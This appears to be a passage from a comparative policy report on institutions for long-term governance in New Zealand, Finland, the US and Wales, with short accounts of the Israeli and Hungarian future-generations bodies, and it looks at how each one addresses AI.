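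The committee's majority backed the single briefing and weakened it further by dropping consultation on the briefing's subject. It said two rounds of consultation had added time and cost, as DPMC had found. It also asked DPMC to seek input from other departments, expected agencies to discuss their long-term issues in annual reviews, and recommended that its successor committee examine the new system after the next briefing. None of these requests is in the law. Labour and Green MPs dissented.

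New Zealand's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* came into force on 3 June 2026. It requires the chief executive of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) to give the Prime Minister and the public service minister one long-term insights briefing in every three-year period from 1 June 2026, so the first could appear as late as May 2029. The public can comment on a draft, and the Prime Minister, rather than the subject minister, tables the final briefing in Parliament. DPMC must also issue guidance to help other chief executives with long-term thinking.

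Politicians and journalists usually describe the change as a cut from 34 briefings to one. The reduction was very large, but 34 is the number of agencies required to produce a briefing. Many wrote jointly, so the first round produced only 19 documents.

### Economy or capture?

The wish to save money and effort explains much of the change. Supporters of the briefings had already called for fewer of them. Menzies and colleagues wanted most briefings to involve two or more departments, and warned in 2024 that tight budgets could end or shrink the programme. DPMC's 2023 review had suggested choosing the topics more centrally. Officials involved in the first round often found it frustrating, and several departments had been consulting some of the same outside experts at once. The cut does not amount to capture, because MPs made it in public and by a vote, and neither opposition party's dissent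 alleged that a minister had suppressed or altered a briefing.

But saving money only partly explains why the government cut the briefings to one. Wilson and the Taxpayers' Union had both described a middle option that would have reduced duplication, and the government had no published cost figures showing it was too expensive. The coalition agreement between the National and ACT parties also promised a public service that would "deliver on the agenda of the government of the day", whereas the 2020 briefings were partly meant to help later governments and opposition parties. Cutting them suited ministers who wanted officials to concentrate on current priorities. It also suited chief executives, who had complained about a duty that took up staff time and could embarrass them before a committee.

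The new arrangement is easier for ministers to capture than the old one. The law now requires DPMC's chief executive to act "independently of all Ministers", which is slightly stronger wording than before. But the same Act requires the Public Service Commissioner, who reviews chief executives' performance, to consult the responsible minister and have regard to that minister's recommendations. For the head of DPMC, that minister is normally the Prime Minister, who also receives the briefing. Chief executives must also compete for their jobs again when their terms end. Under the old system, a timid chief executive spoiled only one of several briefings and the others could still be frank, but now there is only one briefing.

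This is a risk, but there is no evidence yet that it has happened. The subject of the first central briefing will be informative, especially if it avoids anything the government finds awkward. DPMC must still consult on a draft, so outsiders can also check whether unwelcome passages are removed from the final text.

### What a single briefing could do for AI

In principle, a central briefing is a good place to assess AI risk. AI affects policing, schools, hospitals, jobs and national security, and any one ministry would miss how these problems interact. Departments were poor at analysing such interactions in the first round. Menzies and colleagues identified 41 drivers of change in the briefings and found that departments had discussed how one affected another in only 11 cases. DPMC already works across government and helped to write the first-round national security briefing. It could commission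 evidence from each department and combine it in one account for the Prime Minister, who has the authority to act on it.

However, the Act does not require DPMC to cover AI. AI has to compete with climate change, ageing, debt and other subjects for space in one briefing every three years. If DPMC writes a broad survey, AI may get a few pages, and if it picks a single topic, AI may get nothing until the next period. The public has also lost its formal chance to ask for AI to be covered before DPMC chooses a subject. Even a thorough chapter on AI would soon be out of date, as RAND's was.

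Departments may keep analysing AI without the legal duty. At a March 2026 hearing covered by RNZ's *The House* (2026), MP Andy Foster asked the Public Service Commission whether it would write a briefing if it did not have to. The Commissioner, Brian Roche, replied that the Commission would do the work anyway because it had to think ahead to do its job. His deputy, Hugo Vitalis, suggested that public consultation and scrutiny by MPs set the briefings apart. The Act removed both for every department except DPMC, so the MPs who oversee schools, health or defence may never see the ministries' analysis of AI.

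DPMC could restore some of this without returning to 34 briefings. It could include a chapter on AI in every briefing and update it each year, and the House could send the relevant parts to each subject committee.

The same Act now lets the Public Service Commissioner issue binding orders for agencies to restrict or stop using a particular product, service or vendor if this is necessary to manage a risk to national security or the national interest. An order could cover an AI system and take effect within weeks of a warning. Before issuing one, the Commissioner must seek advice from the heads of the security agencies and DPMC, among others, but doesn't have to consider the long-term briefing.

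## Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, has a committee that works almost entirely on long-term issues, whereas New Zealand's select committees had to fit long-term briefings around their ordinary work, and most gave them little time. The Committee for the Future has 17 MPs and prepares Parliament's reply to a report on the future that the government must submit once in every four-year term. It has lasted more than 30 years and other parliaments have copied it, but its effect on Finnish laws and budgets is much harder to identify.

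### How the committee began

The committee grew out of a severe recession that caught Finland unprepared after the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Two MPs with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition, built a cross-party majority for regular government reports on the future and a committee to respond to them. Parliament appointed it as a temporary committee in 1993.

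Many MPs thought the Committee for the Future unnecessary because existing committees could plan ahead as part of their normal scrutiny. Others objected to a permanent committee with no duties over laws or budgets. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making the Committee for the Future permanent, but the full chamber approved the change by 96 votes to 73. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020), the main academic study of the committee, covers this history.

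### The reporting cycle

The prime minister and cabinet choose the theme of the government's report, and the Prime Minister's Office directs the work. Past themes include the ageing population (2004), a carbon-neutral future (2009) and the future of work (2017 and 2018). After receiving the report, the committee consults dozens of experts, relying more on academics than other committees do, and writes a reply about as long as the report. It can widen the reply if it finds the government's theme too narrow.

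The committee's reply can include resolutions on what Parliament wants the government to work on. Once the full chamber approves them, the government must describe its response in its annual reports. A resolution stays in force after an election until the committee ends it, so a new cabinet must also respond to resolutions addressed to the old one. This duty to respond is modest, but New Zealand's briefings never came with one.

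Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, call these resolutions binding, although in 2020 they described them as general guidelines at best. The earlier description fits the practice better. Many resolutions are abstract and spread responsibility over several ministries, which makes them hard to carry out or monitor. The reply also tends to reach the chamber at the very end of the term, when MPs have little time to debate it.

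Parliament's resolutions have changed how the government studies the future. In the current term, all the ministries worked together on the first part of the government's report, as Parliament had asked in the previous term. That part contains four scenarios for the world in 2045, including one dominated by technology giants, and draws on a background review of almost 500 pages. The second part covers a theme chosen by the government. The committee's reply of April 2026, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (Parliament of Finland, 2026), reports that experts who gave evidence thought the government had followed Parliament's requests well.

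### What the committee may and may not do

Besides replying to the government, the committee assesses new technologies and their effects on society, and it can study almost any subject it chooses. The Parliament of Finland's official web page *Committee for the Future* describes these self-chosen projects as the committee's most important work. Between 2000 and 2018 the committee produced 76 publications, on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy. It has four clerks and a research budget of about €70,000 a year.

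The committee does not normally examine bills or budgets, which take up most of other committees' time. It may send those committees opinions, but it issued only 82 between 2000 and 2018, and just one dealt with legislation. It averaged 4.3 opinions a year, compared with 19.6 for all committees between 2009 and 2017. One person interviewed for Koskimaa and Raunio's 2020 study saw opinions as redundant and as merely serving Parliament's formal process.

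Members have mostly preferred that no vote on a law depend on the committee's work. This lets MPs from government and opposition parties discuss a subject without defending a party position, and Koskimaa and Raunio compare the meetings to an academic seminar. But it also means the committee's conclusions reach the people who write laws only if someone else takes them up.

Committees for the future in other countries have worked on legislation. In Chile, the Senate's committee on future challenges played a key role in passing the 2018 law that set up a science ministry, according to *Proactive parliaments* (2025), a report by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments. The law also provided for a council to present long-term national strategies.

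### What documents and interviews show

Koskimaa and Raunio counted the committee's outputs and interviewed 14 people, one of them twice, for their 2020 article. All had been members or chairs of the committee, or senior officials in Parliament or the Prime Minister's Office. The 2024 article draws on 18 interviews from 2019 to 2021, probably including some used in the 2020 article. People so close to an institution have reasons to speak well of it, so their doubts about its influence carry more weight than their praise.

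Interviewees told the researchers that the committee's long reports rarely received much attention in Parliament and that even very good ones sometimes had no effect. In 2024 Koskimaa and Raunio judged the committee's direct effects on policy "selective at best" and found them hard to separate from those of the wider Finnish foresight network, which includes ministries, universities and research institutes.

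That network is older than the committee. Heinonen (2023), in *Finnish National Foresight Process and Practices for Evidence-Based Decision Making*, traces it to the late 1970s. Finland founded a national society for futures studies in 1980, with 14 higher education institutions among its founding members (Heinonen, 2023). Finland was therefore already unusually interested in the long term when Parliament set up the committee, so a country that copied only the committee might benefit less.

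The interviewees did describe indirect influence. They named committee reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes, the policy agreements that Finnish coalitions negotiate after an election. Ministry officials also seem to read the reports more than MPs do. These accounts suggest some influence, but an idea can appear in both a report and a programme because many people held it at the time. Neither article traces a particular clause or sum of money to a report.

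Supporters often point to the committee's former members. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the 2020 study had served on it, and one of them, Jyrki Katainen, said it had significantly affected his later political priorities. However, the committee also attracts ambitious politicians. An undated profile in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, published by EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices, mentions its "rising stars" approvingly. Such people might have become prime minister, and cared about the long term, without joining the committee.

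The same profile places the committee at the core of political power, but insiders have been less sure. In *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, Tynkkynen wondered whether the committee's work added value or duplicated effort, and acknowledged that some MPs see it as second tier.

### Measuring a change in MPs' speeches

*A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) addresses part of the problem of who chooses to join the committee. It measures how much of what each MP said in the full chamber was about the future, and tracks this over time. Because the data come from ordinary debates rather than a questionnaire, MPs could not adjust their answers to please a researcher.

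Hanretty and Koskimaa compared the same people before, during and after their time on the committee, so that an MP's long-standing habit of talking about the future would not be mistaken for an effect of membership. The effect they found was statistically significant but modest. Members spoke roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members, which is one extra sentence across ten speeches of 30 sentences each.

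The comparison cannot rule out every other explanation. Some MPs may join just as their interest in long-term problems is growing for other reasons, such as a new job in their party. Still, the comparison is the best evidence that the committee itself changes its members, and it suggests the change is small.

The study provides little evidence about decisions, because an MP can mention 2045 more often and still vote for the same budget. Finnish parties expect their MPs to follow the party line in committees and in the chamber, so even an MP whose views had changed could rarely show it in a vote. The change could matter more in private, for example when a former member helps to write a party manifesto or becomes a minister, but speeches in the chamber cannot reveal that. The study would reveal more about policy if researchers could link the extra sentences about the future to amendments, spending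 requests or votes against the party.

### The committee's work on AI

The committee noticed AI early. In 2013 it published a report ranking 100 technologies by their possible effect on society, with open data and big data in first place. Its reports first used the term "artificial intelligence" in 2016. When it repeated the ranking in 2018, neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind today's AI, had moved to the top. In 2022 it surveyed the whole field of AI, shortly before ChatGPT came out. New Zealand's departments, by contrast, largely passed over the subject.

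The committee's work continued with a 2025 report on humanoid robots up to the 2040s, which forecast that robots able to converse and learn would spread beyond manufacturing within five to ten years. In April 2026 the committee announced that it would update its technology ranking in May. The update was to name cooperating groups of AI agents and reliable AI systems among the three technologies likely to do most to change how people create value over the next 20 years.

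AI was also one of seven themes on which the committee heard experts for its April 2026 reply. The committee asked how AI could be used to influence people's thinking, what the spread of autonomous agents would mean, and whether young people would still find work. One expert submission described a possible 2035 in which many public services and companies rely on a few AI suppliers, so one faulty update could disrupt dozens or hundreds of processes at once. It also discussed AI systems that write, test and improve their own code, partly without direct human control. An expert reported a 16 per cent fall in early-career employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but no similar fall in Finland.

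These hearings covered some AI topics more fully than RAND's chapter did, notably agents and dependence on suppliers. But the government's scenarios, like RAND's assessment, included no probabilities, and experts told the committee that this made it harder to set priorities. The committee agreed that the government should estimate likelihoods more systematically, but did not include this in its eight proposed resolutions.

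One of the eight, about AI, was a request that the government raise preparedness for the changes AI brings and for uncertainty and continuous crises in general. The text names no ministry, deadline, budget or measure of success, so the committee would have no clear basis for objecting if the government reported next year that it had held a seminar on AI.

The committee's AI studies do not appear to have led to any bill or budget line. Its account of them in the April 2026 reply lists forecasts and publications, but no laws or spending. Several ministries told the committee that foresight in general is not systematically connected to budgeting or resource allocation, and that financial planning still relies largely on information about the past.

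Ordinary parliamentary committees and ministries handle Finland's decisions on AI. The commerce committee examined the European Commission's plan to make Europe an "AI continent" and reported to the Grand Committee, which deals with EU affairs, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Valiokunnan lausunto TaVL 35/2025 vp* (2025). A working group of officials plans how to apply the EU's AI Act in Finland. Minutes from the economy ministry (TEM), *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 31. kokous* (2026), show people from six ministries at the group's February 2026 meeting. The Prime Minister's Office, the Committee for the Future's partner in government, was not among them. Officials can read the Committee for the Future's reports, but nobody has to explain a decision that departs from them.

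There is no sign that anyone has captured the committee. Its April 2026 witnesses came mainly from universities, ministries and research institutes, and none represented a large AI developer. Its small research budget may be a weakness because the committee depends on outside organisations for expertise and to cover part of its research costs. If AI companies offered that help, MPs would need to know who had paid for what.

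### An expert office for the US Congress

The United States once had a very different body for the same purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. By the time it closed, OTA had a professional staff of well over 100 and a budget of about $22 million a year, whereas Finland's MPs write their reply themselves with a few clerks.

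A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties, oversaw the office and approved its studies. Requests usually came from the chairs of congressional committees. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, and the final report set out the advantages and drawbacks of several policies without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers this way.

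The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a much better route to legislation than the Finnish committee has, because the congressional committee that requested a report was often the one that would write the law. In 1983, for example, OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. The review was not the only cause, since trade unions had campaigned against the tests for years, but legislators had it available when they wrote the law.

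Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Republicans had won both houses the previous November after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. OTA was small enough to abolish. Its critics argued that its studies took too long, often more than a year, and that other agencies serving Congress could do the work. Some Republicans had also distrusted OTA since 1984, when it published a paper sceptical of President Reagan's plan for a missile defence shield. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not, and the office closed that September.

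OTA was abolished rather than captured, since nobody had altered its findings first. Money was probably a minor motive, as the office cost a tiny fraction of federal spending. The new majority voted to close it mainly to show that it would cut its own institution too.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by appropriating money. House appropriators tried in 2019, proposing $6 million, but the final budget left it out. The same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expanded its science and technology team, which has since published assessments of AI. Opponents of a revival can point to the team as a replacement.

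Supporters of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) now cite AI as one of their main reasons. Members of Congress have to judge competing technical claims from companies that know much more than they do, and few congressional offices employ anyone who can check those claims. An office that took 18 months over each study would not help them much, so a new one would need to publish short updates between its larger reports. It would also need the right to see developers' internal test results. The 1972 law allowed OTA to issue subpoenas through its board, a stronger power than the homeland security secretary has under the 2022 law on catastrophic risk.

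### Do MPs protect a body they sit on?

Koskimaa and Raunio argue that the Finnish committee has survived partly because MPs created it, run it and continue to protect it. An interviewee contrasted it with Sweden, where incoming governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects. The British and Australian policy units that closed in the 1970s and 1980s fit the same pattern, since both belonged to the executive.

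OTA is a harder case for this explanation, because members of Congress sat on its board. They defended it, as the theory predicts. Amo Houghton, a Republican board member, led the effort to save it in the House against much of his own party. But ownership may protect an institution only when enough legislators share it. OTA's board had 12 members in a Congress of 535, about 2 per cent. Finland's committee has 17 of 200 MPs at a time, or 8.5 per cent, and elections bring in new members, so a good part of Parliament has served on it at some point.

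A less flattering explanation for the committee's survival is that it threatens nobody. Koskimaa and Raunio found that Parliament could abolish it just by changing its standing orders, but that no party or committee had a reason to try. It doesn't delay bills, it costs almost nothing, and foreign visitors admire it. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost more, and it told powerful people that their projects might not work. Koskimaa and Raunio accept that one can see the committee as a "harmless sideshow", and that this has helped it last.

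Harmlessness may not fully explain why Finland's committee has lasted. Britain's Environmental Audit Committee has criticised governments of both main parties since 1997, and Parliament has kept it. In New Zealand, MPs received the long-term briefings but did not write them, and a majority was willing to give most of them up. MPs' ownership of such work seems to help it survive, without guaranteeing that it will, though the cases are few and differ in many ways.

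### Bringing the committee closer to decisions

One possible reform is to have the committee routinely give opinions on the long-term effects of government bills. For AI, it could comment on every bill that regulates or funds the technology, and the committee in charge of the bill would have to respond. Koskimaa and Raunio warn that routine opinions would make the Committee for the Future more like an ordinary committee, with the party conflict its members have tried to avoid. It had already moved a little in this direction, issuing seven opinions a year between 2016 and 2018. Limiting the new duty to a few subjects such as AI would keep most of its work free of that conflict.

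In its April 2026 reply, the committee asked the government to change the timetable and finish the scenario analysis about a year before each election, so that parties could use it in their manifestos and in coalition talks. The government would then choose its special theme in those talks and report on it early in the term, leaving time to act. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo backed the idea in the chamber on 27 May 2026, according to the Parliament of Finland's record of the debate, *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). Orpo, who had led the previous coalition talks, said such a paper would have been very valuable then.

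Timing the analysis for an election could help it influence government programmes, though New Zealand also timed its briefings for an election and many arrived too late. This timing suits population ageing better than AI, because an AI chapter finished a year before the election would need an update before coalition talks began.

The committee wants a law on responsibility to future generations, and all its party groups are drafting a bill together. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo called the idea at least worth investigating. Experts had warned the committee that a loose framework law might create only a weak obligation, which a government could use for show. They also warned against letting a single authority or court decide what future generations need, because its view might be one-sided. They wanted Parliament to keep a role.

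## Wales's duty to future generations

Wales already has the kind of law that Finland's Committee for the Future wants. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 obliges Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and dozens of other public bodies to consider the needs of people not yet born, and it created a commissioner to act as their guardian. Finnish experts warned that a government could use such a law for show, and Wales now has ten years of evidence on whether that happens.

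### What public bodies must do

Each public body must set "well-being objectives" that maximise its contribution to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It must do so under the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), lists five "ways of working" that a body must take into account to show that it has followed the principle:

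- long-term thinking, which means balancing today's needs against the ability to meet later ones
- prevention, or acting to stop problems from occurring or getting worse
- integration, or considering how an objective affects the national goals and other objectives, including those of other bodies
- collaboration with other organisations, or between parts of the same one
- involvement of people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area.

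The government extended the duty to eight more bodies in 2024, which brought the total to 56. The number fell to 55 in March 2026, when the government took a digital services company back into its own organisation.

Although the Act uses the word "maximise", the duty is mostly procedural in practice because each body writes its own objectives. A health board must consider prevention when it plans. It must also publish a statement explaining how it will allocate money to its objectives each year, but the Act does not set the amounts. A board that considered prevention carefully and then spent nearly everything on emergency care would probably have complied.

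### Reviews, audits and reports

Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her. The Commissioner mainly advises public bodies, does research and monitors whether they meet their objectives. Section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives the Commissioner a stronger power to review how well a body safeguards the interests of future generations. The Act also lets the Commissioner require the body to provide information for the review, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

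The body must then take all reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response. Walker called this duty to respond "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have" in evidence quoted in the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the main parliamentary review of the Act.

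The Auditor General for Wales, who audits most of the Welsh public sector, examines whether public bodies follow the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps to meet them. Neither New Zealand nor Finland gave an independent auditor such a role. But the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, told the Senedd committee that the examination duty is too narrow because it focuses on how bodies set objectives rather than how they carry out the Act more broadly.

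The Act also times its main reports to elections. The Commissioner and the Auditor General report before each Senedd election so that parties can use their findings. After the election, the new government has six months to publish its well-being objectives and twelve months to publish a Future Trends Report on the country's likely social, economic, environmental and cultural future. Oddly, this lets a government set its objectives before it publishes the analysis that should inform them. In 2021, the government published its objectives in June and the trends report in December.

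### What ten years of reports found

In April 2025 Crompton, who heads Audit Wales, published *No time to lose*, a summary of five years of audits. It found that the Act had changed conversations and some decisions, but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. The health system was a particular weakness, and bodies had much still to do on workforce, asset and financial planning. Audit Wales had asked for a review of the Act in 2020, but five years later the government had not acted on the request as the auditors had hoped. These criticisms are more persuasive because Crompton supports the Act's cooperative approach.

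The *Future Generations Report 2025*, the statutory report by Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, came out at the same time. It made 50 recommendations and described a mixed record. For example, direct carbon emissions fell 27 per cent between 2015 and 2021, but life expectancy worsened. Neither trend measures the effect of the Act, because British energy policy, the pandemic and public spending also influenced these outcomes.

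Responses to the recommendations are easier to trace. By July 2026, 50 of the 56 bodies had replied, and they had adopted 22 per cent of the recommendations and accepted another 30 per cent, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* briefing for the new government. The Commissioner's office compiled these figures about its own influence, and accepting a recommendation takes little effort. All 13 Public Services Boards, which bring together councils, health boards, fire services and the environment regulator, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before the report. The boards cannot hold money or employ staff, however, so other organisations will have to pay for whatever the assessments recommend.

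The Senedd committee took evidence in 2025, including the views of nearly 350 members of the public, and published its findings in March 2026. It concluded that implementation had been too slow and that the rhetoric too often did not match what people saw in their communities. Members of the public often felt that public bodies ignored their views and consulted them only as a token gesture. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which bodies adopt the Act's vocabulary while acting against its aims. The Finnish experts feared something similar. Several witnesses, including Howe, accepted that it is hard to attribute any particular decision to the Act.

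### The refusal to reserve money for prevention

Walker and Crompton both asked the government to increase spending on prevention. Walker wanted ministers to ring-fence this money, so that bodies could spend it on nothing else, and to raise the amount over time. Crompton suggested that ministers also explore other approaches, such as building prevention into the budget process and protecting it locally.

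The government rejected both recommendations. It said that reserved funds reduce public bodies' freedom to manage their budgets, and that councils had repeatedly asked for fewer restrictions. It also argued that because prevention should shape every decision, separating out preventive spending would be difficult and might weaken the broader approach.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee accepted that ring-fencing risked micromanagement but rejected the second argument. The government has a practical point, because a body could meet a spending target by relabelling what it already does. But nobody can tell whether the Act has increased preventive spending without first identifying that spending. Walker's office has started by mapping it with five bodies, and 32 have committed to take part.

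### Did the Act stop a motorway?

Supporters of the Act often cite the cancellation of a relief road for the M4, the main motorway into South Wales. The Welsh Government had planned a route south of Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe objected at the public inquiry, arguing that the government had misread the Act as permission to trade environmental damage for economic benefits. The planning inspector recommended building the road, but First Minister Mark Drakeford overruled the inspector and cancelled the project in June 2019.

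Drakeford gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, according to a news report reprinted in *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026). The decision letter put cost first and added that the harm to the Levels would have led to the same result. The inspector had reached the opposite conclusion about the same project under the same Act, so the law evidently allowed either decision. Drakeford had also become first minister only six months earlier, and the road was a project of the previous leadership. A new leader with a tight budget and more concern for the wetland could have cancelled it without the Act.

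The Act may still have helped. It gave Howe an official position from which to object and gave Drakeford a respectable reason to weigh the environment more heavily than the inspector had. But no document shows that the decision would have gone the other way without it, so the M4 case is weak evidence that the Act changed an outcome.

The decision has not settled the matter either. Labour cancelled the road while in government but now, in opposition, supports an amended version. The Plaid Cymru government elected in 2026 has ruled out the old route but begun an 18-month study of road-based options, which could include a new motorway. Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that Walker had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". Ames (2026) noted in *In search of the least best solution* that the review before the study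 excluded tolls and road charging because the government was not pursuing them. A body can apparently follow the five ways of working and still leave an alternative it dislikes out of the comparison.

### The dispute over enforcement

Howe carried out both section 20 reviews completed in the Act's first decade. The first, in 2020, covered procurement by nine public bodies (Senedd Research, *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner*). The second examined how the Welsh Government applied the Act. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2022) asked the government for a public improvement plan with deadlines and annual reporting, and officials and the Commissioner's office now monitor such a plan together. The Institute of Welsh Affairs nonetheless told the Senedd committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes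 been enough.

In July 2026, Walker announced a third review, on how ministers and public bodies plan energy infrastructure, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

Nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision in court. Campaigners tried to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets and failed. In 2019 a High Court judge refused permission for a challenge to a school closure, treating the Act as too vague and aspirational to enforce through such a challenge. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, told the committee that some parts could be open to judicial review, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working, although courts can do only a limited amount with procedural duties.

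Critics say that the Act lacks strong enforcement. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, complained that the Act sets out no consequences for decisions that work against the goals. Other witnesses proposed an ombudsman, binding directions from the Commissioner or a power to bring legal cases.

Defenders answer that sanctions would replace cooperation with compliance. Staff who fear a penalty might ask lawyers for wording that would survive a challenge instead of asking the Commissioner for help. Jane Davidson, the former minister who first promoted the law, sees it as a constitutional framework and opposes penalties. The government told the committee that giving people no enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice".

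Witnesses described box-ticking under the present law, which weakens the argument that sanctions would cause it. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, told the committee that bodies often treated the Act as a "tick-box" exercise. Several defenders of the current arrangements would face the sanctions themselves, such as Vale of Glamorgan Council, or represent bodies that would, such as the Welsh NHS Confederation. They may still be right, and they know better than outsiders how officials would react, but the committee had little evidence to test their prediction.

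As a middle course, the committee recommended that the government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges to decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals. Howe preferred a narrower power to go to court when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. Her version looks easier to enforce, because a judge could compare the body's conduct with a specific recommendation rather than with goals as broad as "a more prosperous Wales". Before it won power, Plaid Cymru promised to review the Act, so ministers will have to take a position on both ideas.

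### Why the Commissioner's budget matters

Welsh ministers appoint and fund the Commissioner, who must monitor and sometimes criticise them. The office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion, or roughly five pence for every £1,000. Section 20 reviews, the Commissioner's strongest power under the Act, cost extra. The office used to build up reserves to pay for them, but a change in accounting rules ended that, so a Commissioner who wants to carry one out may have to ask ministers for more money.

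This creates a risk of capture, because ministers can put pressure on the Commissioner without censoring a report or dismissing anyone. They can keep the budget flat and leave the Commissioner to decide which reviews the office can afford. A Commissioner who expects to need ministers' help next year may also soften this year's advice, as New Zealand's chief executives seem to have done with their briefings. By contrast, the Auditor General's budget does not come from ministers.

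There is no evidence that the government has used its control in this way. The committee treated the loss of reserves as a technical problem, and Walker has since announced the energy review. Even so, the committee called the arrangement "unacceptable" and asked the government to fix it before the 2026 election. In the longer term, it wanted the Senedd to appoint and pay the Commissioner, with new legislation in place by early 2029, before the next appointment. That would protect the office from a hostile cabinet, although a government with a majority in the Senedd would still have influence.

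### Two stronger bodies that did not last

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to lead it. Knesset committees had to send Shoham bills in a dozen fields, including health, education, technology and the environment, but not defence or foreign affairs. The commission could demand information from ministries, and committees had to give it reasonable time to prepare an opinion before going ahead. It could not veto a bill, but asking for time could seriously threaten one that ministers wanted to pass quickly, such as a budget law, and Shoham could use that threat to negotiate changes.

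The commission could therefore impose nothing more than delay, and many members of the Knesset came to resent it. They thought an unelected official had too much power over their work, and they complained about the cost. When Shoham's term ended in 2006 they appointed no successor, and the Knesset later repealed the law. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, cited this case to the Senedd committee as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful.

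Hungary's parliament gave its ombudsman for future generations a different set of powers. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints, obtain documents, call on polluters to stop, comment on bills and take part in court cases. His office helped stop a power plant planned near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. It worked on present decisions with future effects, and many of its cases came from the people affected.

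The Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office from January 2012. A deputy took over responsibility for future generations, with a smaller staff and without most of the independent powers. The merger affected the other ombudsmen too, so it does not prove that the government was retaliating against Fülöp's work.

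The reorganisation also ended the term of Hungary's data protection ombudsman early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this had broken EU law, which requires member states to keep data protection authorities independent. No such law protected the ombudsman for future generations. An institution may therefore be safer when both a domestic statute and an outside commitment, such as a treaty, require it.

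The Israeli and Hungarian bodies had stronger powers and lost them within about five years, whereas the weaker Welsh office has lasted ten. Finland's committee, which threatened nobody, also survived. But three or four cases cannot establish a rule, and the Israeli and Hungarian bodies had different powers and different opponents. The right to go to court that the Senedd committee proposes would differ from Israel's model, because a judge would decide whether a public body had broken the law, so the Commissioner could not hold up legislation merely by asking for time.

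### Applying the duty to AI

The Act covers public bodies' decisions about AI, although it does not mention the technology. For example, a health board might plan to use an AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Under long-term thinking, the board would ask whether staff will keep the skills to take over if the supplier fails or raises its prices. Under integration, it would ask how the system might affect ambulance crews or social workers. Under involvement, it would consult patients, including those whom the system is likely to serve badly. Under collaboration, several boards could pay for one thorough test instead of each relying on the supplier's figures.

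The duty's weakness is that it applies mainly to a body's objectives and the steps it takes towards them. A board could publish a sensible objective on digital care and then buy a poor system, and outsiders would find it hard to show that the purchase broke the law. The Commissioner could examine AI purchases more closely through a section 20 review, like the 2020 review of procurement at nine bodies. Such a review could require information from the bodies but not from their suppliers. The UK Parliament also controls most of the law that would bind AI developers, such as data protection and product safety, so the Welsh duty can do little about how a company trains or tests a model.

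Welsh reports have only begun to apply the Act to AI. The 2025 statutory report has chapters on climate, health, culture, the economy, food and budgets, but none on AI, and the Senedd committee's report does not discuss it. Walker's strategy names AI as an area of focus, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists it with food as a "critical focus". Walker has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (*Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*), but the Commissioner cannot impose one. Data centres are still a natural subject for the Act because they need land, water and electricity, and Welsh public bodies make many of the planning and environmental decisions involved.

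Walker wants the Senedd to set up its own Committee for the Future, according to Business News Wales. Such a committee could question ministers on AI between the Commissioner's statutory reports, the next of which is due in 2029.

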